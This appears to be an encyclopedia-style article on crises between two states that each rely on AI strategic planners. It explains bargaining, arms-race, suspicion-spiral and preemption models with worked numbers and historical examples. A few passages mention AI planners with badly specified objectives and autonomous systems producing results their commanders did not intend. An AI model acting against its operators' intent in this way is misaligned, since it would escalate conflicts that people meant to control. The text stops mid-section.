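# Escalation between rival AI strategic planners

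## The basic concepts of a crisis between two planners

Escalation between rival AI strategic planners is a topic in international security and AI safety that concerns crises in which two opposing states each rely on an AI system to plan military and diplomatic moves. The central question is whether such crises would end in war, a standoff or a settlement. A strategic planner here is a system that chooses or recommends a side's moves in pursuit of a given objective. Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Economists and political scientists developed much of the theory for human leaders before the technology existed, using the simplifying assumption that leaders calculate. AI planners may fit that assumption better than people do, or may fail to fit it in different ways.

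Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a strip of borderland. A's planner can recommend keeping the troops in barracks, mobilizing them, offering a partition or attacking, and B's planner has the same options. Each planner is optimizing, which means that it picks the action with the best expected result by its own objective. The expected result is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Whether mobilizing is wise for A depends on B's reply, which B's planner picks by making the same kind of calculation about A. A planner preparing for a flood would not have this difficulty, because a river does not respond to forecasts about it.

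As of November 2026, armed forces use AI to prepare decisions, but no state is known to have put an AI planner in command. The Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley, told a House subcommittee in May that the Maven Smart System, a shared digital picture of operations, had over 50,000 users, from forward units up to the President, and had supported the campaign against Iran (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, comes closer to planning. Its software agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds, but they do not select or strike targets autonomously, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute and scored 97 percent for viability, against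 48 percent for human planners who took about 19 minutes, though War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* cautions that the vendor had cleaned the data beforehand. Chinese researchers tested a "digital chief of staff" for battalions in a simulated amphibious landing and reported a command cycle 43 percent faster, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, which cites the South China Morning Post. These systems work on targets, battalions and staff papers. Two AI planners in command of rival states remain hypothetical, and the evidence about them comes from theory, laboratory games, simulated crises and surveys.

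However, an adviser can matter nearly as much as a commander. In the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, explains that automation bias leads people to treat an algorithm that is right 80 percent of the time as though it were right 90 or 95 percent of the time, and gradually to hand over control to it. He thinks people are really worried about a regional commander delegating a large war to an algorithm. He adds that the United States wants no AI in the core of its nuclear command. A model that treats the planner as the decision-maker therefore fits an advisory planner to the extent that its superiors follow its advice.

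### Best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which one agent's best action depends on what she expects others to do, and theirs on what they expect of her (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Game Theory*). A *best response* is the action that does best against a particular action of the rival. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither side can gain by changing its own action alone. Encyclopedia.com's *Game Theory* describes an equilibrium as an outcome in which each player acts optimally on its beliefs about the others and those beliefs are correct. In any other outcome, at least one player has chosen badly or misread the situation. An equilibrium need not be good for either side.

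A *dominant strategy* is an action that is a best response to everything the rival might do. A planner that has one doesn't need to predict what its rival will do. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the two moves here are attack and restraint. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
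| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for attacking. A does better to attack in both cases, so attacking is dominant for A and, since the table is symmetric, for B too. Two optimizing planners therefore end with 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Greater intelligence doesn't help them, because a cleverer planner would find the same best responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* calls the four payoffs temptation (5), reward (3), punishment (1) and sucker (0). Only their order matters here, so raising the temptation payoff to 100 would not change the argument.

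A real crisis may not have this order of preferences. If both sides preferred mutual restraint to attacking a restrained rival, the table would be an assurance game, in which peace is also an equilibrium. If mutual attack were the worst result for both, it would be a game of Chicken, in which the best response to an attack is to give way. The table also omits the option of dividing the territory, which is available to states in a territorial dispute and makes war much harder to explain.

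### Fearon's bargaining model

The political scientist James Fearon gave this difficulty its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which starts from the fact that wars recur even though they are costly. He models crisis bargaining, which is negotiation over a disputed prize when either side can resort to force. The prize is worth 1, and a settlement gives x to A and 1 − x to B. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. The costs of fighting are cA for A and cB for B, both measured relative to the value of the prize. A side that cares intensely about winning therefore has low costs in this sense, even if it expects heavy losses.

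War is worth p − cA to A, which is A's chance of winning the whole prize minus its costs, so A will accept any larger share. War is worth 1 − p − cB to B, so B will accept any settlement that gives A less than p + cB. The settlements that both prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range, from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war to both sides.

If the odds are even (p = 0.5) and fighting would destroy 0.1 of value for each side, war is worth 0.4 to each. Together they would get 0.8, with the other 0.2 lost to the fighting. Any division that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the territory is better than war for both sides.

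A planner can prefer war to the status quo and still prefer a bargain to war. Suppose that A holds only 0.2 of the territory today and that war is worth 0.4 to it. A would rather fight than keep what it has. But B would rather hand over another 0.3 than fight, and A would rather accept that offer, which brings its share to 0.5, than fight for the whole. A's gain from war over the status quo explains why A makes a demand. It does not explain why the demand ends in war, which is puzzling because two optimizers should accept an available bargain that both prefer to fighting.

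Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that A would win, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each values a certain half at least as highly as an even chance of all or nothing. Fearon finds the last assumption plausible for national leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. Whether it holds for a planner depends on how its objective is written. A planner that gets credit only for controlling the entire territory places no value on 0.6 of it, and will prefer even a poor gamble to any partition. An objective that leaves out casualties is less of a problem because it only lowers the planner's costs of fighting, but this narrows the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. With even odds and costs of 0.01 on each side, that range runs from 0.49 to 0.51.

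### Why optimizers might still fight

Fearon gives three reasons why rational sides might fail to reach a bargain within the bargaining range: private information combined with a motive to misrepresent it, an inability to commit, and an indivisible prize.

Private information is something that one side knows about its own strength or aims and the other does not. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. If A knows that B's costs are 0.1, it demands 0.6, the most B will accept, and B agrees. But suppose A is unsure, and thinks it 60 percent likely that B's costs are 0.3 and 40 percent likely that they are 0.1. Demanding 0.6 still brings A 0.6 for certain. Demanding 0.8 succeeds if B's costs are high and leads to war, worth 0.4 to A, if they are low. On average, the larger demand brings 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64. An optimizing planner therefore makes the larger demand and accepts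 a 40 percent chance of a war that a better-informed planner would have avoided. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions and provided A's own costs are not too large, A's best demand carries some risk of war.

A cannot learn B's costs of war just by asking, because B gains by claiming they are low whether or not they are. In Fearon's model, announcements that B can make without penalty change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least as long as A does not choose its demands at random. A signal is informative only if a less determined side would hesitate to send it, and the obvious signals of that kind, such as mobilizing troops, can themselves make war more likely. In July 1914 Russia told Germany that it could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering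 in St. Petersburg".

Secrets about strength work in a similar way. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies, but it could not have convinced the Russians of its chances without explaining how it meant to win, which would have made winning less likely. If A puts its own chance of victory at p and B puts its own at r, no division is acceptable to both once p + r − 1 exceeds their combined costs of fighting. With costs of 0.1 each, this happens when p + r exceeds 1.2.

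Under Fearon's strict definition of rationality, two planners with the same information would estimate the same odds of winning, so they could disagree only if one knew something the other didn't. Actual planners might also disagree because they had different training data or combat simulations. Fearon classes such disagreement as bounded rationality, and he suspects that it may matter more than secret knowledge of capabilities. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their chances of winning because the other side had stood firm.

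Two sides can go to war because they cannot commit to a deal, even when neither is hiding information. A commitment is a step that binds a side to a later action it might otherwise not take, and no higher authority enforces commitments between states. Suppose A is growing stronger, and its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.5 to 0.8. B can expect 0.4 from fighting now. After the shift, the bargaining range will run from 0.7 to 0.9, leaving B with 0.3 at best. To avoid war now, A would promise B a permanently larger share, but once stronger, A would have a strong incentive to break that promise. B therefore fights now because it expects more from war than from the deal it would have to accept later.

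Fearon works this out for a dispute that recurs every period, in which each side values the next period at a fraction δ of the present one. If A's chance of winning is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on, B attacks at once when δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)². The closer δ is to 1, the smaller the shift in A's favor needed to prompt an attack, because B suffers the war's damage once but would live with the worse settlement in every later period. Patience therefore makes this kind of war more likely. The same problem underlies the prisoner's dilemma, in which both planners would welcome a pact of restraint but each would break it.

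Fearon finds the third answer, that the prize is indivisible, the least convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but states can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, and in principle they can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have allocated construction contracts by lottery. When states do none of this, the reason is usually domestic politics. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is a kind of commitment problem rather than a separate answer. A lottery over the throne would be less destructive than a war over it, if the loser could commit to accepting the result.

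Fearon proves mathematically that the range exists. He supports the claim that these obstacles cause actual wars with historical illustrations but no statistical test. He also concedes that secrecy and the lack of an enforcer are permanent features of world politics, so neither alone can explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. Erik Gartzke's 1999 paper *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is almost like explaining why a coin landed heads. The model is thus more useful for identifying what can go wrong between two planners than for estimating how often it will.

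A crisis between two planners can take several courses. In an escalation spiral, each side escalates in response to the other, perhaps because of precautions that neither meant as threats. In mutual preemption, each prepares to strike first because it expects the other to strike soon. In a commitment race, each tries to bind itself before the other does, so that the other has to adapt. In brinkmanship, a side applies pressure through a shared risk of disaster that neither fully controls. This favours the side with more resolve, meaning the one that will run the greater risk rather than give way. Under mutual deterrence, neither side attacks, because each expects to lose more from retaliation than it would gain by attacking, and the dispute can go unsettled for decades. The planners may also reach an agreement that human leaders could not, if each can inspect how the other makes its decisions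 and can bind itself on condition that the other does the same.

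## How reactions and suspicion build into a spiral

In the simplest escalation spiral, each side sets its level of arms by applying a fixed rule to the other side's level, with no planning. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson began working on such rules during the First World War, and they became one of the standard models of an arms race.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Let x be A's level of arms and y be B's. Richardson's equations give x′ and y′, the rates at which the two levels change over time:

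x′ = ky − ax + g

y′ = lx − by + h

The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms. The term ax, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A's arming because a side that already has many weapons finds it harder to pay for more. The constant g is A's grievance, which makes A arm even if B has no arms. The corresponding numbers for B are l, b and h. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that x and y can stand for military spending, warships or even hostility, and that the period can be months or centuries. In a crisis, x and y might stand for brigades on alert.

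If B's level stays fixed, A's level stops changing when ax = ky + g, so each extra unit that B holds eventually leads A to add k/a units. Likewise, each extra unit that A holds leads B to add l/b. A full round of reactions therefore multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. The race settles if kl is less than ab, because each round is then smaller than the one before. If kl is greater, the rounds get larger and both arsenals grow without limit.

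If two identical sides have k = l = 0.4, a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 0.1, each round of reactions multiplies any increase by kl/(ab) = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Both sides settle at a level of 1, where the reaction (0.4) and the grievance (0.1) together equal the brake (0.5). If a crisis pushes both up to 3, each then changes at a rate of 1.2 − 1.5 + 0.1 = −0.2, and they drift back down to 1.

If k and l rise to 0.9 and everything else stays the same, a round of reactions multiplies an increase by 3.24. Starting from 1, each side's stock of arms reaches about 9 after five units of time and about 68 after ten. Removing the grievances would not help, because any stock of arms on either side, however small, would start the same growth.

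Delay can also destabilize a race that would otherwise settle. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, prove that even when ab exceeds kl, the balance becomes unstable if both sides act on sufficiently old figures. By their formula, the stable example can tolerate a delay of up to about 1.75 units of time. With a longer delay, each side keeps building after the reason for it has passed, then cuts back too far, and the swings widen.

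In this model, faster decisions are safe only if information about the rival arrives correspondingly faster, because k, l, a and b are all rates per unit of time. If planners made all four ten times larger, ab would still exceed kl, but the longest tolerable delay would fall to 0.175.

The evidence that states behave like this is weak. According to Smith, Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took the exponential growth in spending as support. But spending would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry pushed it up regardless of the enemy. Smith reports that most surveys of later work found limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both went nuclear. The equations also don't model the decision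 to fight, so an arms race that grows without limit could end in bankruptcy instead of war.

### Two pricing programs and a market crash

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers on Amazon produced an unusually clear example of a spiral between fixed rules. The biologist Michael Eisen described it in a post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which is preserved in the AI Incident Database. A member of his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each.

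Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook, presumably to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed to charge more.

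Each rule made some sense by itself, but the product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so both prices rose by 27 percent a day, and neither program had an upper limit. At that rate, a price of $135 passes $23 million in 51 days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, apparently because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

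The Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 did more damage. Within little more than half an hour, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9 percent below its opening level and recovered much of the loss. According to the regulators' report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the fund manager Waddell & Reed had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts. The program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, who use programs to trade in fractions of a second, found too few outside buyers and began rapidly trading the same contracts among themselves. These trades added to the volume, and the program's rule called for faster selling as volume rose.

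Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in the transaction records that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place the new orders that led to the recovery.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries that there could be a "flash war", like a stock market flash crash. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes automated forces reacting to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently, but Scharre sees no good way to do the same in a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that militaries adopt automatic safeguards modeled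 on circuit breakers. However, an exchange can stop all its traders at once, while a state that pauses its own forces can't be sure the enemy will pause too.

There are also reasons to doubt that militaries would let a spiral get that far. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle how AI affects the risk of nuclear escalation. He notes that leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, that modern militaries test their systems strictly, and that faster detection of a missile launch could give people more time to think. He expects states to take the most dangerous risks with AI when they doubt that their nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate.

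The flash-war analogy is strongest for systems that resemble the trading programs. Scharre has in mind swarms of drones responding to each other along a front, perhaps several decades from now. The analogy is weaker for a strategic planner that can forecast the result of its own moves.

### What foresight changes

Richardson thought that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". An optimizing planner would calculate where its reactions were leading. In the explosive example, one side can end the race alone if it accepts being the weaker one. Suppose that A's planner knows B's rule and stays at 1 whatever B does. B's arms then stop growing when 0.9 − 0.5y + 0.1 = 0, which gives a level of 2. If A instead cuts its arms to 0.5 and stays there, B stops at 1.1.

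Following a fixed rule is also risky when a rival can predict the results. Eisen and the people he talked to soon began thinking of ways to exploit sellers whose prices they could predict to the fifth significant digit. A planner that recognized such a rule in its rival might provoke the rival into ruinous spending or into sending its forces to the wrong place.

Optimizers may still escalate, because arming can be a dominant strategy, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. Smith mentions that the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations like Richardson's from the strategies of two sides that each optimize their strategy for a nuclear war. In that case, how strongly each side reacts depends on its objective and its options, and a planner would revise that reaction if the race were leaving its side worse off.

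If both planners could see from the start how much they would eventually need, they would have little reason to build up to it through a long series of reactions. Limited budgets and factory capacity might slow them down, but B's latest move would not surprise A. For each step to cause the next, something has to change between steps, and for an optimizer that is most likely its belief about what the other side wants. The other side's aims also determine whether A can safely accept the smaller arsenal in the example above. Being outarmed two to one by a frightened neighbor may be tolerable, but it could be disastrous if the neighbor means to invade.

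### Jervis's two readings of the same arming

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis compared two accounts of how such beliefs go wrong. In his *spiral model*, both sides mainly want security. Side A arms itself to be safe, but side B can't be sure of A's reason and arms itself as well. A knows it means no harm and assumes B knows this too, so it takes B's arming as a sign of hostility. In the *deterrence model*, B does want to expand and is looking for signs of weakness. B arms to prepare for further demands, and any concession will encourage it to make them.

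The two models recommend opposite policies in response to the same event. If B is frightened, A should show restraint, because further arming will make B more frightened and more dangerous. If B is expansionist, A should arm, because restraint will encourage B to expand. The years before 1914 are the usual example of mistakenly arming against a frightened rival, and the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s is the usual example of mistakenly showing restraint toward an expansionist one. Even in hindsight, it can be hard to tell which kind of rival a state faced. Many historians think the continental powers had aggressive aims before 1914, as Andrew Kydd acknowledges in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997).

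Writers often attribute growing suspicion to psychological bias, such as A's failure to see how threatening it looks to B. AI planners might lack some of these biases. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests that AI systems could in many ways be the perfect strategic agents, free of fear, loss aversion and other human limitations. If spirals depended on bias, replacing human leaders with such planners might prevent them.

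### Kydd's model of rational suspicion

Kydd shows that suspicion can grow without bias. In his model, each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and it doesn't know which kind the other is. Each also gathers some of its own intelligence about the other, which leaves some security seekers trusting and others fearful. In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers build weapons, while trusting security seekers don't. A buildup therefore means that the other state is either greedy or afraid, so a rational observer has good reason to worry more.

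A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose A's planner assigns a probability of 0.3 to B being expansionist and 0.7 to B being peaceful but fearful. It estimates that an expansionist state would arm in any given month with probability 0.9, and a fearful one with probability 0.6. B then arms. The probability of B being expansionist and arming was 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the probability of it being fearful and arming was 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. A's new estimate that B is expansionist is therefore 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 0.39. If B arms again the next month, the same calculation raises the estimate to about 0.49.

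Suppose that arming lowers A's payoff by 7 and that facing an expansionist unarmed would lower it by 20. A should then arm once the probability that B is expansionist exceeds 7/20, or 0.35. A held back when its estimate was 0.3, but B's first move raised the estimate above 0.35, so A arms. If B's planner reasons about A in the same way, A's move may lead B to arm further. This spiral can develop even when both states are peaceful and both planners reason correctly from what they know.

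However, a rational planner must also become less suspicious when its rival shows restraint. In the example, an expansionist holds back with probability 0.1 and a fearful state with probability 0.4, so a month of restraint by B would have cut A's estimate that B is expansionist from 0.3 to about 0.1. A's estimate for next month, averaged over what B might do, is still 0.3. A rational planner may well become more suspicious, but it can't expect to in advance. If B is peaceful, it has a 36 percent chance of arming in both months (0.6 × 0.6), so a run of false alarms is possible but not typical with these numbers.

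The second step of the calculation also treats B's behavior in the two months as independent evidence, which is wrong if A armed in between. A's arming gives a fearful B more reason to arm, perhaps as much as an expansionist B has. If both kinds of state arm with probability 0.9, A learns nothing from B's arming about which kind it faces. A planner that accounts for its own side's effect on B should therefore often stop updating its estimate just as the arming speeds up.

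A planner that overlooks this effect will badly overestimate the chance that B is hostile. Suppose it assumes a peaceful B would arm with probability 0.2, when the true figure is 0.6. One month of arming then raises its estimate that B is hostile from 0.3 to 0.66, and a second month raises it to 0.90. This is the error Jervis described, and a planner could make it without any emotion, for example because its training data covered the rival's maneuvers in more detail than its own side's. Suspicion can spiral without this bias, but the bias can make the spiral much faster.

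### Reassurance that costs something

A state caught in a spiral could tell its rival that it is peaceful, but this achieves little because an aggressor would say the same. Claims about resolve achieve little in Fearon's bargaining model for the same reason. In 1907, according to Kydd, the Kaiser told a journalist from the *Daily Telegraph* that Germany was building its navy for use against the Japanese. The claim was so implausible that it worsened relations with Britain.

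A gesture is reassuring only if a peaceful state is willing to make it and an expansionist state is not. Suppose A is considering withdrawing its bridging equipment from the border, and winning B's trust is worth 3 to A whatever its intentions. If A is peaceful, it loses 1 by withdrawing, because its defenses become slightly weaker. If A is planning an invasion, it loses 5, because the invasion has to wait. Overall, a peaceful A gains 2 by withdrawing and an expansionist A loses 2, so B can infer A's intentions from whether it withdraws.

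If the equipment were obsolete, an expansionist would give it up too and B would learn nothing. If withdrawing it left the border defenseless, even a peaceful A would refuse, because it would lose 4. Kydd makes the general point that a concession must be risky enough to persuade the other side, but not so risky that a peaceful state would refuse to make it. An expansionist may also value B's trust more than a peaceful state does, since a trusting neighbor is easier to surprise. The concession then has to hurt an expansionist more before it convinces B.

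Kydd finds that weak states, and states for which arms races and war are costly, are especially likely to signal peaceful intentions by not building arms. By the same logic, a technology that made arming and fighting cheaper would make such restraint rarer. Whether AI makes them cheaper is an empirical question, but a side that can copy its software at little cost has less reason to limit how much it deploys than it would with battleships.

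### Reading a planner with unfamiliar objectives

The calculation above depends on estimates of how often each kind of state arms (0.9 and 0.6). A planner can base these on a long historical record for human governments, but there is hardly any record for states that act on the advice of an AI system. Such a state may also be neither expansionist nor fearful. An AI planner that gets credit only for holding the whole disputed strip, for example, would refuse any partition of it but might ignore the rest of B's territory. An observer who classed it as an ordinary expansionist would expect it to keep expanding after it had won the strip, while one who classed it as fearful would waste concessions on it.

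An AI system's action may also reveal less about the government behind it. CNAS warns that autonomous systems will follow their programming even when the result is not what the commander intended. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre says a human officer can work with an ambiguous instruction to use force in self-defense without starting a war, but he is not confident that AI systems will understand the consequences in the same way. If A knows that B's planner may have misunderstood its instructions, A should draw weaker conclusions from B's deployments, which makes a provocation less alarming and a withdrawal less reassuring. In simulated crises, language models playing rival leaders have also misread each other.

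A planner could in some ways be easier to read than a president. Its designers write down at least part of its objective, and anyone with a copy can run it through thousands of hypothetical crises to see when it arms. A human leader's intentions can't be examined in either way. But states have strong reasons to keep their planners secret and to show a rival a more peaceful version than the one they use. They can also replace the software overnight, so years of observed restraint would be a poor guide to what the new version will do. CNAS sees the same uncertainty about military strength, which may become harder to judge from outside as capabilities move into software, though AI used for intelligence analysis could make it easier to judge.

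An unfamiliar planner is probably harder to interpret when its rival can observe only its moves, because the rival has no reliable figures for the calculation. Access to the planner itself could reverse this, if the rival could check that it was examining the system in use.

A security seeker won't attack because of suspicion alone, even if the suspicion is badly mistaken. It may instead arm and wait, at considerable expense. In Kydd's model, two security seekers are in danger of going to war only if there is a first-strike advantage, meaning a side does better by striking first than by being struck first.

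## Striking first for fear of being struck

Preemption means striking first because one expects the rival to strike soon. It differs from preventive war, which is an attack on a rival that will be stronger later, as when B attacks a rising A in Fearon's commitment problem. Preemption requires no shift in power, and it can happen even when neither side wants anything the other has.

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling (1980), begins with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to, and the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar thinks so. Schelling wanted to know whether this reasoning could lead two rational players to fight, with each round of "he thinks that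 I think" adding to the danger.

### When waiting is the best response

The standard model of this predicament is the assurance game, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but does badly if it alone shows restraint.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does best by matching its rival's choice to wait or strike, so the game has one equilibrium in which both wait and another in which both strike. A's choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to strike.

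Call that probability q. If A waits, it gets 4 when B waits and 0 when B strikes, for an average of 4 − 4q. If A strikes, it gets 3 when B waits and 1 when B strikes, for an average of 3 − 2q. Waiting is better when 4 − 4q is greater than 3 − 2q, which is true when q is below 1/2.

Now suppose better targeting raises the payoff from striking a waiting rival from 3 to 3.8. A still prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. But the average payoff from striking is now 3.8 − 2.8q, so A should wait only if q is below 1/6. A planner that would have waited at a 40 percent chance of attack now strikes at 20 percent, although its aims are the same.

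The threshold depends on how much A loses from each of the two possible mistakes. If A strikes a rival that would have waited, it gets 3.8 instead of 4, a loss of 0.2. If A waits and the rival strikes, it gets 0 instead of 1, a loss of 1. By Schelling's formula, A should wait as long as the odds of an attack, q/(1 − q), are lower than the first loss divided by the second, which here is 1 to 5.

### Schelling's all-or-nothing result

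Schelling gives each player a fixed probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, an accident or a mistaken view of its own interests. For an AI planner, the cause might be a software fault or a badly written objective. He assumes that both players know both probabilities, and that they will choose mutual restraint if both can see it is the best outcome for each of them.

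He finds that the fears don't compound. If both probabilities are below the threshold, each player knows the other has no reason to strike in self-defense, so it has nothing to fear beyond the original risk of a mistake. If either probability is above the threshold, one player strikes to protect itself, and the other foresees this and strikes too.

In the game with a surprise payoff of 3.8, suppose each planner has a 15 percent chance of attacking by mistake. Both choose to wait, and the risk of war is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent. If B's chance of a mistake rises to 20 percent, A's best response is to strike, B knows this, and war is certain. A small deterioration in one side's software can therefore raise the risk of war greatly or hardly at all, depending on how close its error rate was to the threshold at which the other side strikes.

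A side may even gain by giving up its ability to surprise the other. Suppose A can no longer catch B unprepared, so striking gives it a payoff of only 1 whatever B does. A should then wait unless B is more than 75 percent likely to strike. If B has a 20 percent chance of making a mistake and can see that A can no longer surprise it, both can wait again. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, where one should buy the other a padlock if the other can't afford it.

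Fear compounds if players become gradually more likely to attack as the danger rises, rather than making an all-or-nothing choice between attacking and waiting. A nervous householder facing a burglar behaves this way, and his nervousness frightens the burglar. Schelling notes that a group voting on war can do the same, because a few more members vote to attack when the estimated danger rises. An AI planner that only advises may have a sharp threshold for recommending an attack, but the cabinet that receives its estimate may still become gradually more likely to attack as that estimate rises.

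### How a small suspicion can spread

Schelling's result depends on both sides knowing the size of the original risk. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two states that are unsure of each other's preferences, each deciding whether to build a new weapon. They note that the model can also describe the decision to attack.

Each state knows its own cost of building the weapon but not its rival's. Suppose the cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, being the only unarmed side means a loss of 2, and being the only armed side is worth 0.01. There is a 1 percent chance that a state's cost is below 0.01, in which case it will arm whatever its rival does. A state facing even this 1 percent risk does better to arm if its own cost is below about 0.03. The chance that each state arms is therefore at least about 3 percent, and at that level of risk, states with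 costs up to about 0.07 also do better to arm. Repeating this reasoning raises the chance to 15, 31 and 62 percent, and then every state arms.

All of this happens in the two sides' calculations, before either acts. A government that stopped after two steps would put the risk at 7 percent and usually stay unarmed, but an optimizing planner that followed the argument to the end would always arm. Reasoning further ahead helps a planner avoid Richardson's spiral, but it makes things worse here.

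Whether the suspicion spreads to everyone depends on how many states have intermediate costs of arming. Baliga and Sjöström's condition for it to spread is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a state's cost is below c and d is the loss from being the only unarmed side. Suppose that 1 percent of states still have costs below 0.01 but all the others have costs above 0.5. The 1 percent risk would then lead only states with costs below 0.03 to arm. No other states have costs that low, so the spread stops at the first step.

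It can also stop if one side's preferences are public. If states that always arm are rare enough and that side's cost of arming isn't too low, there is an equilibrium in which it and almost every possible rival stay unarmed. A state that could prove what its planner was pursuing might therefore calm a crisis without learning anything about the other side's planner.

Talking can help too, even though every state wants its rival to disarm and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, ordinary states and the most aggressive ones, which always arm, both send a friendly message. Fairly tough states, which mainly want to match their rival, send a hostile one. If both states sound hostile, both hold back, because each has revealed that it will match restraint. If only one sounds hostile, both arm. If both sound friendly, ordinary states hold back,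 at the risk that the rival is an aggressive state that will arm. They can accept that risk because the fairly tough states, which would have armed out of suspicion and given others a reason to arm, have identified themselves. If the most aggressive states are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström warn that this result doesn't apply to war if the first-strike advantage is large. Each side may then want to attack even a peaceful rival, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Talk also can't repair a faulty warning system.

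*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) applies similar reasoning directly to attacks. In its model, the two sides have slightly different information about how much peace is worth. If both sides have the same payoffs, peace survives this uncertainty only if it beats a successful surprise attack by more than attacking simultaneously beats being attacked while waiting. In the assurance game with a surprise payoff of 3, both differences are 1, so peace is exactly on the boundary. If the surprise payoff is 3.8, the first difference falls to 0.2 while the second stays at 1, so both sides attack.

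Such small doubts matter because of their effect on a planner whose estimate of the value of peace falls exactly at the point where it would switch from waiting to striking. It can't tell whether its rival's estimate is slightly higher or slightly lower, so it must treat the rival as equally likely to wait or strike. If peace is worth V, waiting brings V/2 on average and striking brings (3.8 + 1)/2, or 2.4. Waiting is therefore better only if peace is worth more than 4.8. Two planners that both know it is worth about 4 will attack, even if their estimates differ only slightly. More accurate intelligence doesn't solve the problem unless both sides have the same information and know that they do.

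Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that when each side fears a surprise attack, more weapons on both sides can make peace less stable, because the weapons may harm the victim of such an attack much more than the attacker. Unequal strength can make peace more stable, provided the weaker side can still make an attack unprofitable. If one side is overwhelmingly stronger, who attacks first barely affects the outcome, so neither has much reason to preempt. By this reasoning, two evenly matched planners may be in more danger from each other than two unequal ones.

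These models assume that aggression encourages aggression. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) presents a later bargaining model in which this is true only when the losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, a more aggressive rival makes a state less inclined to fight.

### Warnings and the time to check them

A planner's estimate of q will often come from a warning system. Schelling points out that such a system can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. With the same equipment, reducing one error increases the other.

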